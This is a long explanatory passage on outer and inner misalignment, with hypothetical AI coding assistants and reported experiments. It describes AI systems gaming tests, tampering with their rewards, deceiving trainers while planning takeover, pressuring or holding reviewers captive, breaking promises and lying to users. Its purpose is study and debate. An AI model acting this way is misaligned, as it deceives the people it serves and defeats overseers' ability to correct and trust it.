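Better data could break the tie. Suppose that reviewers give in to pressure in 1 per cent of training cases, and that Pressuring behaves in those cases as it does in deployment. If the company has someone check the patches and rewards only useful ones, Pressuring's average falls to 0.892 while Useful's stays at 0.9, so the objective passes. If the company rewards merges regardless, Pressuring's average rises to 0.901 and the objective still fails. The training-distribution definition can therefore distinguish M from Q, but only if the training data includes cases where they differ.

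A small, predictable error in the data can do more damage than a large random one, because the definition compares the best aligned policy with every unaligned one. If the checkers miss useless patches at random, Useful stays ahead until they miss about eight in nine. But a policy that could predict which patches nobody would check, and pressured reviewers only over those, would overtake Useful even if such cases were rare.

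Researchers often worry that people will be unable to evaluate advanced AI systems' work. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run* argues that a method that is perfect on paper could fail just as badly if the people carrying it out make ordinary mistakes.

A critic replied that outer alignment is not a data quality problem. The right cosmic rays hitting a processor might also happen to produce an aligned system, the critic argued, but that wouldn't make outer alignment a cosmic ray problem. In the critic's view, perfect data might work in principle, but a real solution has to use data that developers can obtain, and they have to choose the data and the model's architecture together. The author responded that several respected proposals use generic objectives such as reinforcement learning, and that none of them would work without good enough data. One of these proposals is debate,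 in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

The definition has a deeper problem if Π includes every possible policy. For any aligned policy, another behaves identically on the training data and disastrously elsewhere. Both earn the same average reward, so no aligned policy can outscore every unaligned one unless training covers every situation. As an example, a commenter on Wentworth's post imagined labeling every training input 0 and every deployment input 1. The label alone is enough to cause an outer alignment failure, because "be aligned" and "be aligned during training" then earn the same reward.

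One solution is to call a policy aligned if it behaves well on the training distribution. Pressuring would then count as aligned, and the tie would be harmless. The data-based definition may have been intended in something like this way, since it came with an explanation that the focus on outer alignment was not meant to diminish the importance of robustness. But an outer aligned objective would then provide no assurance about what the system will do in use.

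### Programmers, people and human values

The 2019 paper compared the objective with the programmers' intended goal. Hubinger's later definition depends on what people would judge harmful, so the programmers are no longer the only people whose judgement counts, though neither text presents this as a change of target.

The outer alignment entry on a wiki maintained by alignment researchers has changed several times. An early version was about whether the loss function matched the intended goal of its designers. A later version opened with the problem of finding a reward function that captures human preferences, and kept the sentence about designers further down. It also equated conveying the full intention behind a request with conveying all of human values and ethics. The entry's scope also changed, from defining a training set in one version to selecting a reward function in the next.

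Recent surveys vary just as much. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes misalignment as a failure to match "human intentions and values". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems do "what we want them to do", which leaves open who "we" are. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), definitions of misalignment share the idea that the goals or behaviour are "unintended or undesirable from a human perspective". That paper adds that it would be unsurprising for AI agents to be misaligned to some degree in this broad sense. An argument that misalignment will lead AI to disempower humanity therefore needs a much stronger sense of misalignment.

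These targets usually match because most designers want things that other people find acceptable. But suppose a company wants its coding assistant to hide spyware in customers' programs. It could reward the assistant for hiding spyware, or mistakenly reward it for writing clean, useful patches.

| Standard for the objective | Rewards spyware | Rewards clean patches |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the programmers' intended goal | Passes | Fails |
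| It matches human preferences or values | Fails | Passes |
| It encourages nothing unintended or undesirable | Fails | Fails |

In the last row, "unintended" means unintended by the designers. No objective can meet this standard if the designers want only what everyone else rejects. The reward for spyware fails Hubinger's 2020 definition because people would judge the resulting actions harmful.

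Still, using the designers' wishes as the standard usefully separates the technical problem of making a system do what someone wants from the political problem of what they should be allowed to want. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets would give governments a means of regulation. But by this standard, calling a system "aligned" doesn't mean it is good, since a spyware assistant could be perfectly aligned.

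### Laboratories and official reports

The DeepMind paper defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developers. It uses "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harm caused by something in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. The spyware assistant is not misaligned by this definition, because its developers intend the harm. It doesn't fit the paper's other three risk areas either. Misuse requires a user who acts against the developer's intent, mistakes are harms the developer did not intend, and structural risks are harms that nobody intends. Shah, Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas are not exhaustive.

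In a blog post about the same work, Google DeepMind (2025) used two other targets. It said that advanced AI has to be aligned with human values, and it described misalignment as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions. In its example, someone asks an AI system to buy cinema tickets, and the AI hacks into the ticketing system to take occupied seats, so the intentions at stake are the user's.

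The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Unlike the DeepMind definition, this one does not require harm. If the spyware company's assistant acquired the goal of writing clean code and refused to plant spyware, it would be misaligned under the international report's definition but not under the DeepMind paper's.

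OpenAI had to rank people's wishes when it wrote its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced a revision in October 2026, explained that models need to understand "human intentions and values" to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the order of authority, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change.

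In this scheme, "developer" means a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's model, whereas in the DeepMind paper it means whoever creates the AI system. If the spyware company were such a customer, OpenAI's boundaries would override its wishes, but if it trained its own model, its wishes would come first.

The revised Spec also covers how far a model should look past what people ask for. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a model predicts that a user might regret sending an angry email, it may raise this, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

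The DeepMind paper gives a hypothetical example of the failure this guards against. An AI system helping to plan a city settles on a layout most residents would dislike. It believes they would agree if they knew better, so it fabricates polls and hides negative feedback. The system could justify this under a definition based on what people would want on reflection, but not under one based on what they actually say. The drawback of the second definition is that people's instructions often leave out things they care about.

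The Spec is a published target for model behaviour, not a training objective. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Newsroom America reports that the company is exploring new training methods to teach the values. A model could depart from the Spec because its rewards fail to capture what the document specifies, or because it generalised badly from rewards that do. Only the first would be an outer alignment failure under Hubinger's definition.

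### Newer names for the outer problem

Many recent works describe the problem in other terms. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with "reward misspecification". It discusses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that competently answered questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes, and reports a conjecture that this resulted from goal misgeneralisation rather than a flaw in the reward. A 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues likewise contrasts goal misgeneralisation with specification gaming, in which the designers' specification has a flaw they did not foresee.

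These terms are not exact synonyms for outer misalignment, or even for one another.

| Term | Source | What is at fault | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misspecification | *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | The training objective | "Our intentions or values" |
| Goal misspecification | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A goal given by a developer or user | The intended goal |
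| Specification gaming | Shah, Irpan and colleagues | The specification, including the reward function or training data | The designers' wishes |
| Reward hacking | *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* | Training objectives or rewards | Human intentions |

The international report's definition also covers users, who instruct a finished model but do not usually train it. A careless request to a deployed assistant could therefore be a case of goal misspecification, even though it does not involve the training objective. The DeepMind definition includes training data, which Hubinger wanted to leave out.

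Researchers who use the newer terms also disagree about how to classify the tie between Useful and Pressuring. The company's rewards fit both goals, so the specification is incomplete. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says under-specification is a frequent cause of goal misspecification, which it equates with outer alignment failure. Shah, Irpan and colleagues treat an underspecified objective as a source of goal misgeneralisation, and use "specification gaming" only for incorrect specifications.

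## Can a particular failure be classed as outer or inner misalignment?

Researchers often label a failure "outer" or "inner" to say whether the objective or something else in training caused it. Rohin Shah's informal quiz of January 2023, the source of the coding assistant example, tested how consistently they apply these labels.

### The quiz

In both scenarios, programmers train an AI system by rewarding it for useful changes to a program, and they judge every change correctly, as the coding assistant's reviewer does. In the bare scenario, the deployed system holds people captive and makes them merge worthless changes all day. The deception scenario is the same, except that the system noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes only to win the programmers' trust while it planned a takeover.

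Shah put both scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called the bare scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the deception scenario inner misalignment. These answers are hard to reconcile because the deception scenario is one way the bare scenario could happen. Anyone who is sure the deception scenario is inner misalignment should call the bare one either inner or ambiguous.

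Someone could consistently give both answers by assuming that deception is unlikely. If every deceptive case is an inner failure, a researcher who is 90 per cent sure that the bare scenario is an outer failure must put the probability that the system was deceptive all along at 10 per cent or less. Shah doubted that this explained the answers, since he expected most researchers to find deception fairly likely given the bare scenario. One reader replied that they had reasoned in roughly this way, though with less confidence.

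Shah considered three other explanations. People may say "outer" when a story is about the training process and "inner" when it is about the model's reasoning. This fits the answers, but most failures involve both a training process that produced a bad model and a model whose reasoning led to harm. People may also use "inner" to mean deliberate deception. Shah thought this usage unhelpful because an AI system would deceive people in the vast majority of catastrophes. Or the respondents may have assumed that he had told them everything relevant, and so that a story that didn't mention deception didn't involve any. He found this plausible but thought it was probably wrong, because researchers are used to scenarios that describe only behaviour.

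The quiz is weak evidence about what researchers believe on reflection. The group was small, Shah reported no exact counts, and the respondents changed their minds quickly once they discussed the scenarios. Shah was much less confident that they would be confused if they had time to think.

### Sorting by objective, feedback or cause

Shah examined three ways to make the labels precise. One, which Shah and colleagues used in their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation, compares objectives. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment. By this standard, Pressuring is an outer failure if the company's objective was M and an inner failure if it was Q. Which objective the company had again depends on whether it would have rewarded a pressured merge.

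One reader of the quiz preferred to define the objective as the physical process of people responding to the system and clicking a button. Under that definition, both scenarios are mainly problems with the reward. The reader thought the distinction between outer and inner misalignment was useful only when the objective is a program whose results in new situations are clear.

One such case comes from the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as an example of goal misgeneralisation. The failure is clearly inner misalignment, because a program gives the reward for reaching the coin, and anyone can work out what reward it would have given in the new levels.

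Researchers can also sort failures by the feedback the system received in training. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system behaved badly in new situations. This avoids the question of how the company would have treated a pressured merge. It still requires some hypotheticals about actions the system did not take, such as what reward it would have earned for leaving out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. Shah saw a practical advantage in this approach because the label helps developers choose a remedy. They can improve the feedback after an outer failure and train on more varied situations after an inner one.

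A failure can be hard to classify because it is unclear what counts as bad feedback. Feedback might be good if it rewards good outputs and no others, or it might also have to depend on whether the system chose those outputs for good reasons. The answer to the quiz depends on which of Shah's two standards is used.

| Method of sorting | Bare scenario | Deception scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By objective, if it is M | Outer | Outer |
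| By objective, if it is Q | Inner | Inner |
| By feedback on outputs | Inner | Inner |
| By feedback on outputs and reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

None of these methods gives the most popular answers, which were "outer" for the bare scenario and "inner" for the deception scenario.

A commenter objected that sorting by feedback leaves some failures out. A system might cause a catastrophe during training, even though the feedback was good and the system met no new kinds of situation. Shah proposed picking the moment when the system starts to carry out its plan and counting everything before it as training.

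Mixed cases are harder to classify. Shah, Irpan and colleagues, in the 2025 DeepMind paper, describe a version of the coding scenario in which the reviewers make mistakes. The system is rewarded for the number of its changes that go into use, including some with subtle faults, and learns to take shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later, with more permissions and less oversight, it plants a vulnerability that lets it install code unsupervised. They give two possible reasons. One is incorrect inputs to training, because faulty code earned rewards, and the other is flawed cognition, because the system acquired a long-term goal of getting its changes into use. They warn that these categories may not be clearly separable. Sorting failures by whether the feedback was correct would require a threshold for how many bad rewards make a failure outer.

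Classifying failures by their root cause is meant to handle such mixed cases. A failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect rewards, and inner if it was the model's inductive biases. Shah thought this was an improvement for intuitive purposes but hard to make precise, because there is often no single root cause.

*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders exploited a glitch in the simulated physics to throw a ramp that the seekers needed out of the play area. People usually blame the reward function for rewarding this way of winning, but fixing the physics would also have stopped the hiders. For CoinRun, the post suggests changing the levels, the learning algorithm or the reward, for example by giving more reward for reaching the coin quickly. This speed bonus seems unlikely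 to work, because as long as the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that wants to reach the end earns the same bonus as one that wants the coin. But the root cause could still be either the levels or the learning algorithm, and the agent's behaviour doesn't show which one it is.

### Ngo's framings

The root-cause approach comes from Richard Ngo, who proposed several definitions. The first, in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022), is based on how a policy that earns high reward in training behaves in a new environment without retraining. If it behaves incompetently, its capabilities have failed to generalise. If it behaves competently and as people would wish, it is aligned. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the failure is outer if the original reward function would score the behaviour highly, and inner if the score would be low.

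This classifies Pressuring the same way as before, as an outer failure under M and an inner failure under Q. Ngo acknowledged that the distinction blurs when the new environment is very different from the old one, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it. A commenter pointed out that "competent" also needs a definition. It can't mean "high-scoring", because inner failures score badly, or "desirable", because neither kind of failure is desirable. Another suggested that behaviour is competent if it does well on some reward function that an observer would find reasonable. Without the word "reasonable", all behaviour would count as competent, since every policy is optimal for some reward function.

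**How far different rewards would have helped.** Ngo's next definition classifies a failure by its cause, which he suggested measuring by how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and inner if the model's inductive biases were so strong that even large changes would have been unlikely to prevent it. Suppose the company had mistakenly rewarded twenty pressured merges among ten thousand patches. If withholding those twenty rewards would have produced Useful instead of Pressuring, the failure is outer.

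The original example has no such mistakes to correct, because every training reward was right. Pressuring is therefore an inner failure by this test, even if the company's objective was M. The same case is an outer failure by the behavioural test. A reader asked Ngo whether his definitions all identify the same failures, and this example shows that they do not.

The classification also depends on what developers are able to reward. Ngo mentioned speculative proposals to base rewards on a network's internal activations as well as its actions. If these worked, developers could perhaps have penalised whatever distinguishes Pressuring from Useful inside the model, and the failure would then be outer. Ngo considered this an advantage of his definition, because turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is progress towards fixing it.

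Ngo prefers to define a learned goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the model's estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. It is a final goal if the correlation remains strong after controlling for other features, and an instrumental goal if the correlation becomes much weaker. On this definition, a model is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences, and a model with no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

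Researchers could apply this to the coding assistant by comparing its estimates for equally useful patches, some merged and some refused. If it rates the merged ones higher, merging may be a final goal. If it rates them equally, it probably values merging only because of its connection with usefulness. The training data contain no such pairs, so researchers would have to construct them.

A misaligned goal is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. Ngo expected that preventing misaligned goals this way would be difficult in highly capable systems. Models with many different goals could earn as much reward as an aligned model by acting deceptively, and goals can generalize to unfamiliar tasks in many ways. Even small departures from human preferences could lead a model to pursue its goals by harmful means.

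The evidence for goals in Ngo's sense was incomplete when he wrote. DeepMind had trained an agent to play Quake III and found neurons in it that responded when an opponent took the agent's flag or a teammate held one. These neurons represent outcomes that matter in the game, but nobody knew exactly how they influenced the agent's behaviour.

Some systems keep learning after release, as the coding model Composer does from its users' responses. For these, Ngo asked how easily new feedback changes the system's goals. If feedback changes them quickly and the system still causes harm, developers could have prevented the harm with better rewards during deployment, and he called this an "online outer alignment failure". If the goals are hard to change, the cause must lie earlier in training, and the failure may be outer or inner by the previous definition.

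Ngo saw no need for a sharp boundary between goals that take ten updates to change and goals that take 100,000. If one is needed, he suggested basing it on how quickly the system could cause a catastrophe, an idea he took from Paul Christiano. If a system can disable human control in a handful of steps, even very good feedback has little time to work. A commenter argued that such a system would probably also alter its own training so that unwanted feedback had no effect.

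### Reward tampering

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. Suppose the coding assistant gains access to the company's records and changes a refusal to a merge. The recorded reward is 1, but it would have been 0 without the change. By Ngo's behavioural test, the failure is outer if "the original reward function" means whatever the records contain, and inner if it means the reviewer's decision.

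Ngo thought neither label seemed right for tampering failures, so he put them in a third category. He did not expect tampering to be a major source of misaligned goals, because interfering with the physical machinery of reward is complex and only an already misaligned system would be likely to try it. He made one exception, for systems that might learn to manipulate their human supervisors during training. This could count as tampering, but he thought it was similar enough to other misbehaviour that it could usually be classed as outer or inner misalignment. Pressuring a reviewer is close to this borderline, since the reviewer is also the source of the system's reward.

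*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* instead says that tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Irpan and colleagues attribute one case of tampering to a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained AI systems in environments that offered opportunities for minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and the systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. Naming both causes seems more informative than any single label, because it explains how training led to tampering. Ngo's third category identifies what the system did but not the cause.

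### The case for keeping the distinction

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the distinction for training in which rewards depend only on a system's external behaviour. Such training can go wrong by rewarding the wrong behaviour, which he calls an outer failure, or by rewarding the right behaviour when the system has the wrong reasons for it, which he calls an inner failure. On this view both quiz scenarios are inner failures, because training never rewarded the system for doing something its programmers did not intend. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP (2025), similarly described inner misalignment as bad behaviour that comes from inductive biases and that training never rewarded.

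Byrnes's distinction can help developers decide what to change. Once a reward function rarely rewards the wrong behaviour, it is about as good as a function of behaviour alone can be, so developers who still have a problem should change something else, such as the training environment.

The distinction breaks down if training also takes account of what the system is thinking. Rewarding the right behaviour done for the wrong reasons is then a mistake in the feedback, so the inner failure is also an outer one. Byrnes's defence of the distinction therefore applies only when developers train on external behaviour alone, which he believes is almost certainly a terrible plan.

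Even within these limits, applying the labels requires knowing what happened in training. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a page of his short posts, Byrnes treats his outer and inner misalignment as more or less synonymous with specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, respectively. He later discussed reports that o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, lied and cheated on users' tasks. He objected to the common description of this as reward hacking, because a deployed model receives no rewards. The same behaviour could have come from different kinds of training. o3 may have earned rewards in training by cheating, which his categories would make an outer failure. Or its training may have been cheat-proof but made it ruthless about getting results, and this then generalised into cheating, which would be an inner failure.

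Developers are better placed to tell whether a failure is outer or inner misalignment. In response to Byrnes, a commenter quoted Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the test cases, as a result of reward hacking during training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to a similar explanation for o3. But even if developers find some bad rewards in the training records, the model might still have behaved badly without them.

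Shah replied to Byrnes that the distinction could still apply when a system receives feedback on its thinking, if developers define good feedback as feedback that encourages the right behaviour for the right reasons. His main objection was that most failures will be complicated mixtures of outer and inner misalignment, so any definition based on feedback still has to specify how much bad feedback makes a failure count as outer.

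### Parts of a plan

Shah concluded that researchers should stop trying to sort every failure. A few are clear, such as the racing boat that went in circles to collect rewards (outer) and CoinRun (inner). He thought the concepts more useful for organising a plan to build aligned AI, and gave an example:

1. Decide what counts as good feedback.
2. Build a process that gives good feedback on any action in any situation.
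3. Look for new situations in which the system would act badly, and correct this by adding them to its training or changing its design.

Building the feedback process roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and looking for new situations roughly corresponds to inner alignment. But the boundary depends on what the developers decide at the start. If they decide that good feedback must consider a system's reasons, then detecting deception is part of building the feedback process, although researchers traditionally class it as inner alignment. Shah would rather avoid both terms and discuss the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and what the model knows that its overseers do not.

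*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* (Leong, 2024) traces much of the confusion to narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. Suppose developers reward a system for answering questions correctly, and it kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy ones. A penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this, which suggests an outer failure. But the failure could also be inner, because the reward seems correct for answering questions and few people would expect to have to mention kidnapping. Leong proposes specifying which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process.

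The coding company could decide that the reward only has to score patches correctly, and that the rest of training must keep the assistant from pressuring reviewers. Pressuring reviewers would then be a failure of the rest of training. If the company had instead decided that the reward should penalise pressure, the same behaviour would be a failure of the reward. The label depends on how the company assigns these responsibilities, but assigning them also lets the people designing the reward know what it has to cover.

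A commenter on Leong's post distinguished two uses of the terms, in an explanation Leong thought was probably better than his own. When the terms describe threats, outer misalignment is catastrophe caused by bad rewards, and inner misalignment is catastrophe that happens whether or not the rewards are bad. When they describe parts of a plan, outer alignment requires a reward process that would lead to good enough outcomes if the system maximised it as well as it could, and inner alignment requires that the system robustly try to maximise it. This version of outer alignment is easier to achieve than Hubinger's, which considers every possible model. For example, the company would not need a reward that penalises copying reviewers' private files if its assistant had no way of reaching them.

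Developers can also address a threat without carrying out the part of the plan that shares its name. The commenter's example was AI control, which aims to keep a system from causing catastrophe even if it is misaligned. Control addresses the threat of inner misalignment without achieving inner alignment. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the division even as a plan, arguing that it replaces one hard problem with two harder ones.

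## Does training on a correct objective produce a system with the right goals?

Treating outer alignment as a separate problem makes sense only if a good objective helps to produce a good system. Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) criticizes a plan that he thinks underlies much discussion of the two terms. In this plan, developers write an objective that captures what they want very closely, train a system on it, and get the system to care only about scoring well on it.

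Turner takes the plan from an AXRP interview in which Paul Christiano described a system that has internalised a good objective and does no other optimisation. He also quotes Hubinger's later definitions, in which outer alignment is the problem of finding a reward function such that a model optimising for it would be desirable, and inner alignment is the problem of making training produce such a model. Hubinger's 2020 definition of outer alignment covered only how optimal policies behave, whereas in the later one the reward function is the model's goal.

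### Caring about the grade

Suppose developers want an AI system to make diamonds, and they train it with a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the system chooses plans by their grades, whereas a system that cared about diamonds would choose plans by whether they yield diamonds. The two systems make the same choices only while the first can think of no way to get top grades except making diamonds. If the grader overrates a plan, only the first system has a reason to pick it. Turner compares the first system to a sociopath who cares only about making toasters, in a world where the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds.

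The coding assistant can still have this problem, even though the objective Q is the share of patches that really are useful, because no company can reward usefulness directly. It has to reward the result of some check, and an assistant that cared only about that result would have no reason to prefer a useful patch to a useless one that passes.

The grader would therefore have to be right about every plan the system could think of. Turner is 95 per cent confident that no grader could do this against a superintelligent system. The number of possible plans is enormous, the system searching them would be extremely capable, and real tasks rarely have a clear test of success. Improving the grader as the system improves would not remove the requirement, because the grader would have to meet it at every stage.

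Turner also points out that researchers have not found an objective that is safe to maximise for human values, for making diamonds, or even for duplicating a single strawberry and then doing nothing else. He infers that the difficulty lies in robust grading rather than in the complexity of human values. This is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because researchers would also have failed if alignment were hard however it was framed. The failures also come from thought experiments rather than trained systems.

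Turner considers a defence of outer alignment: some objectives are harder to exploit than others, even if none is perfect. He answers that these differences disappear under strong enough optimisation. That is a good answer to anyone who judges objectives by their optimal policies, as Hubinger does, but it is less convincing for a system too weak to find the objective's remaining flaws.

### The example of human values

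Turner argues that a robust objective is also unnecessary, because people acquire their values without one. Human learning depends on brain circuits that produce reward, for example in response to sugar, but people do not act mainly to activate those circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends gives up all future reward to act on values that earlier rewards helped to form.

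Maximising the output of the brain's reward circuits would not be safe either. Turner cites a 1986 case report about a woman with an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation so pleasurable that she spent whole days on it and neglected her family and her health. In the plan's terms, human values are an inner alignment failure on an objective that is not outer aligned, yet they are the only human-compatible values anyone has observed. This analogy differs from the one with evolution because the training signal is the brain's own reward over a lifetime, not reproductive success over many generations.

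One objection is that AI systems need not learn as people do. Turner accepts that the differences are important and estimates that the evidence from humans is worth about one bit, enough to double the odds against the outer and inner approach. That estimate may be too high. The human case shows that an imperfect signal can produce acceptable values in one kind of learner, but some people grow up with values that almost everyone else finds appalling.

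### Reward as a training signal

Turner's positive claim is that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. The arithmetic of reinforcement learning makes this clearer. In the simplest policy gradient method, a system with parameters θ takes action a in situation s, receives reward R, and changes as follows:

θ ← θ + αR ∇log π(a | s)

Here α sets the step size, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the same action more likely. The reward also scales the step and, if negative, reverses its direction. The rule does not require the system to represent the reward or to prefer more of it. Turner compares the reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, without valuing lifted paws.

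The rule uses rewards only for actions that the system took. Two companies, one with M as its objective and the other with Q, would therefore make identical updates and, given the same random choices, end up with the same assistant, even though only Q is outer aligned under Hubinger's definition.

Training can be viewed as optimising a network for reward or as a series of updates to the network. According to Turner, Rohin Shah calls the first view the "Newtonian mechanics" of deep learning and the second its "quantum mechanics". The second is more accurate but harder to reason with. Turner is happy to use the first for chess, where the whole position is visible and a program can check who won. Developers can reward wins without asking what a reward for capturing the queen would teach the network.

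His criticism applies to any plan for aligning a system to a robust grader, but he says he does not object equally to everything people have called outer and inner alignment. He approves of asking which values an AI system should have and then which rewards would produce them, though he wants a different name for the first question. He also likes Hubinger's "training stories", in which developers describe the model they hope to get and explain why training would produce that model and not another.

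### The harm done by bad rewards

The best reply to Turner is that, on his own account of training, an objective that rewards bad behaviour will tend to reinforce it whatever goals the system has, because each reward makes the rewarded action more likely. A company that rewards an assistant for merges obtained by pressuring reviewers strengthens that habit, whether the assistant cares about merges, cares about reward or has no goals at all.

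In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) turn this into a general method. They treat training as selection among cognitive patterns, the parts of a system's internal processing that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to select it. In their example of a coding agent, the reward combines the number of tests passed with a score from another model, so any pattern that raises the total has an advantage. The result also depends on how likely each pattern was to begin with.

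The reply has experimental support. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four controlled environments that assessed language models in flawed ways. The models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests and overstating how sure they were of their answers. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or rose while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training, or became harder to remove once the models had learned them.

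Turner agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour. The reply shows that developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour that a system is likely to try during training. Hubinger's condition is much stronger, and Q fails it if Intrusive, the policy that copies reviewers' private files, is merely possible. But if the assistant never copies files during training, Q never reinforces copying.

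### Models that follow their grader

Turner has argued that agents probably won't end up mainly optimising their own reward. If they do, an objective's optimal policies matter again, because such a system would look for whatever behaviour scores best, including behaviour that exploits errors in the grading.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested how far this happens. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that the model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Alexander Meinke, a co-author, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). The boat that went in circles was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides against cheating only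 because a grader would catch it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, because it does what its designers intended.

As that second example suggests, a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook passages, describing what the grader rewards and what some other authority prefers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader favoured option f and the other authority favoured its opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the rate at which a copy chooses f, the measure is

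gap = R(grader favours f) − R(grader favours the opposite)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over users' preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the models might have treated them as false or detected that they were being tested. Describing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a model might infer that users share it and follow it to help them.

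The team tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, its results pointed slightly more to the grader than to users, even for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

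They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run of OpenAI's model o3 that included no safety training. Most of the tests used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints favored the grader's preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law more than the earliest checkpoint did. This increase was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others. How much the checkpoints favored one of the other authorities over another changed comparatively little.

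In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
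|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

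Both copies of the late checkpoint had gone through the same reinforcement learning, with the same objective, yet one broke its promises almost ten times as often as the other. No one could have predicted this difference from the objective and its optimal policies alone. If the objective penalises broken promises, it meets Hubinger's definition of outer alignment whether or not the trained model keeps its promises.

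Adding training cases helps less here than it did with Pressuring, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the checks will pass them all and earn the same reward as a model with the right aims.

The findings count against Turner's prediction but do not refute it. A model can side with the grader against particular rivals without caring only about reward, and the measure also counts models that please the grader as a means to some other end. Other evidence suggests that beliefs about graders affect how some models behave. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that when researchers suppressed the representation of a grader inside its model Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The broken promises do, however, illustrate Turner's warning about systems that care about the grade.

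The team also tested two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, and compared them with the original versions. On one choice of programming style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for another open model, Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so training on specific hacks seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general. This supports the reply to Turner, since the flawed rewards affected more than the behaviour they directly reinforced. It also means that listing an objective's optimal policies misses some of the damage a bad objective can do.

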